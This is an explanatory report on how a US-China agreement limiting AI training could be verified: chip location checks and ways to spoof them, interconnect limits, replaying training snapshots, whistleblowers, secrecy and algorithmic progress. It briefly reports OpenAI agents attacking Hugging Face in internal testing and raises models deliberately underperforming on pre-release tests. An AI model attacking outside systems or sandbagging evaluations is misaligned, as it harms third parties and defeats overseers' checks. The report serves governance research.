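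Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which one side can demand access to a suspicious site. These sites would often be military, so a government that refused might be hiding an AI site or protecting other secrets, and the other side could not tell which.

### Chips that report where they are

A chip can help prove its location by replying to a message from a server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond and must make a round trip, so if the reply arrives within t milliseconds, the chip is within about 100t kilometers of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore in eight milliseconds is at most about 800 kilometers away and therefore not in China. Indirect cable routes and slow processing make a chip seem farther away than it is, so some chips will look suspicious even though they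 are where their owners say they are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that using several servers in different places can narrow the estimate.

Making a chip appear closer than it is takes more effort. A smuggler could use a radio link, since radio signals travel about 50 percent faster than light in ordinary fiber. An attacker could also take over the server that does the measuring, or extract a chip's secret key and use it to respond from another machine. Avellar and Grunewald nonetheless rate the method as highly effective and cheap, at under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method doesn't track chips during shipping, and chips disconnected from the internet can't respond. It therefore shows which chips have stopped responding, but investigators still have to find them.

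Congress is close to requiring something like this. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms on advanced chips sent abroad, to detect their diversion to countries such as China. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

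Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense act. Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century, but this one was not yet law. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where chips are.

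The bill may achieve less than its supporters suggest. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to issue the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" visits. Rehman, a self-described amateur, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that a company can move evidence before a visit it expects. The Super Micro case supports that objection.

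Chinese officials have reason to distrust chips that report to an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Each new tracking rule gives Beijing another argument for buying Chinese chips, which American software cannot monitor. Under a treaty the distrust would be mutual, because Washington would be unlikely to accept data reported by Huawei chips.

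### Slow links between chips

A rule could let chips answer users' questions but make it hard to train a large model on them, by allowing fast connections within small groups of chips and only slow ones between groups. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a model can answer questions on a small group. Inspectors can check cables more easily than programs, and five of the eight proposals include a limit on connections between groups.

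A group of 16 chips that produces 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second needs to send out only about 40 kilobytes a second. Training a model with a trillion parameters across many groups requires each group to share its changes to the model thousands of times. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange is two terabytes, which would take more than a year and a half to send at 40 kilobytes a second.

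The figures are illustrative, and better engineering could weaken the barrier. If researchers compressed the data a thousandfold, an exchange would take about 14 hours. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that make limits harder to enforce. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss. Slow links would also hinder some legitimate uses, such as producing video.

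### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors can test a developer's description of its work by repeating some of it. In Shavit's scheme, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer keeps records that explain how training produced them. A check could then go as follows:

1. The inspector picks two successive snapshots at random.
2. A computer that both sides trust starts from the earlier snapshot and repeats the declared work, with the declared data and code.
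3. The inspector compares the result with the later snapshot.

If repeating part of a run gives the result the developer reported, the developer probably did what it claimed in that part. Repeating 1 percent of a run takes roughly 1 percent of its computing power, so the check is practical. But chips working in parallel don't always produce the same numbers, and allowing for small differences gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues also worry that a developer could design data and code to pass the test.

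Repeating declared work doesn't reveal what else the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues therefore propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work all of a site's chips did, then checking that the declared work adds up to that total. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data traffic of a whole cluster as raw evidence of how its owner used it. Neither technique can detect a cluster that inspectors don't know about.

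### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, group the options for checking compliance into six largely independent layers. One is security features built into chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one tapping the connections between them and the other measuring things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. In principle, each layer could expose a violation on its own, so a violator would have to evade all six.

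The main studies reach different conclusions about how soon governments could use such methods.

| Study | How ready? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once | Inspectors have constant access to the chips, and research limits apply too |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Staff-based layers soon; a cheat could get around the chip and sensor layers for now | Covers only activity that uses thousands of chips |
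| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Rules on data centers not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort | Secrets stay protected, and training can spread over many small sites |
| Avellar and Grunewald, 2026 | Checks on chip exports within about a year | It is enough to make evasion more expensive |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026 | Known chips controllable now, hidden sites not reliably findable | Ignores legal and political obstacles |

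Much of the disagreement comes from how much disruption each proposal would allow. Confirming that a chip is switched off is far easier than determining what a running chip is doing without seeing the owner's secrets. MIRI's treaty would give inspectors physical access and stop much of the activity in question, so it could be verified with today's tools. Harack and colleagues, a large group organized by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, want companies and armed forces to keep using AI while inspectors learn as little as possible, which requires equipment that nobody has yet built at scale. Since neither government is willing to stop AI development, the Oxford estimate is probably the better guide, and it counts only from the start of a serious effort.

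A narrower disagreement concerns chips that report their location. In June 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called the location protocols relatively straightforward but warned that a cheat could fool them, since current chips probably aren't secure enough against tampering. Fifteen months later Avellar and Grunewald counted location reporting among the techniques that could be in place within about a year. Nvidia had begun building the software in the meantime, but the two studies also set different standards, and a method that makes smuggling more expensive can still fail against a government.

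The verification layers that rely on staff are the closest to being ready for use, but they probably favor Beijing. A worker in California who learns of a secret training run can go to a newspaper or a lawyer, while a Chinese engineer would have good reason to keep quiet, since police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about a disease. Baker and colleagues consider ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but say it is unclear how effective a whistleblower program would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

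### What each side would have to reveal

Harack and colleagues call the conflict between keeping secrets and proving compliance the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Checking a training run by repeating part of it requires access to the model's weights. A list of data centers would show a rival which sites to bomb or sabotage in a war.

The main proposal is a data center that both governments have inspected down to the hardware and code, possibly in a neutral country. It would take in encrypted evidence and release only a verdict, such as "this run stayed under the cap". Monitoring devices that both sides had vetted could be fitted outside the chips, so Beijing would not have to trust an American processor. Building this would be slow because each side's engineers would have to look for flaws planted by the other's intelligence services, and finding none would not prove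 that none existed.

Military AI would be the hardest case. A rule that exempted the armed forces would let each government legally hide the systems the other fears most.

### Efficiency gains and models already released

The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls every year because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose it falls by two-thirds each year. A hidden site with 10,000 chips that now needs 289 days to match a training run of 10^26 operations would need 96 days next year, 32 the year after and 11 the year after that. An inspection schedule that works at the start would be far too slow three years later.

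Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this problem for a pause agreed by two rival powers. As available computing power grows during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In his model, cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. If the two countries also conduct matched and verified safety research, cooperation can last about 25 months, or almost 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved. These figures depend on his calibration and are not forecasts. In the model, a paused leader also stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests, because the country behind gains partly by copying and has less to copy as it catches up.

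Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improve, but they would then have to monitor smaller sites, for which satellites would be of little use. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms. Such research leaves much less physical evidence than a large training run, so they would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores methods for checking such limits.

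A cap on training would do nothing about models that are already available. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4×10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5×10^24. MIRI's proposal also forbids adding more than 10^23 operations of further training to an existing model. 16 chips could perform that many operations in about six months.

Most of these rules would also have missed the accidents that led governments to discuss an incident channel. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so requiring tests before public release would have been too late. A useful rule would have to require containment checks before a developer uses a new model internally. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even at small scale, where most of their methods cannot reliably detect it.

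### The employees' letter of July 2026

Many people who build AI systems have asked for better tools to check them. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Willison (2026), a blogger who covers AI, it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for help building the means to slow down if that ever became necessary.

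OpenAI endorsed the aim of the open letter from frontier lab employees. The company wrote that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the newsletter writer thezvi. The letter was easy to sign because it called for preparation without committing any company to slow down. The signatories also addressed only the US government, although it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept tools that Chinese engineers had no part in designing.

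Baker and colleagues had already listed what such an effort should fund, including research, pilot programs and contests in which outsiders try to defeat the equipment. A joint pilot could start with a few hundred older chips in each country running a published model. Neither side would have a secret to protect, and both would learn whether the other's engineers would tolerate a sealed monitoring device on their machines.

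### Four promises under the four tests

A declaration of large data centers is precise if it lists addresses and chip counts. If a government left out a large site, satellite images and sales records would probably reveal it within months, though a carefully hidden one could escape detection. Governments would be strongly tempted to omit sensitive sites because declaring them brings no direct benefit, and neither government has proposed a penalty for omissions. In a crisis, either side could stop updating its list, but the other would still have the information already disclosed.

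Notice of a large training run is harder to check. The threshold would need to apply to the total operations across linked data centers, or a developer could split a run into pieces that each fall below it. Without monitoring equipment in the data center, the other side might learn of a 29-day run only after it had finished. An unannounced training run is also less likely than a missile launch to be mistaken for an attack, so a government has little to fear from staying silent.

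If the US and China agreed to test AI models before release, anyone could see when a model was released and whether its developer had published test results. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the released model was the one tested, or whether it had deliberately performed badly on the test. This agreement would be easier to keep than a cap because a delay costs companies much less. It would still not cover models that companies or armed forces use only internally.

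A cap is the most precise of the four promises because it is a number, but it is also the one a government would gain most by breaking. If a secret training run produced a lasting lead, the promise might not be self-enforcing, however quickly the other side found out. In a crisis, a government could expel the inspectors and finish a 10^26-operation run in 29 days on 100,000 declared chips, or in three days on a million. The cap would hold mainly because the other side could restart its own chips in response. This threat would deter China more than the United States as long as the United States has far more computing power, because the country with more chips would finish first if the agreement suddenly collapsed.
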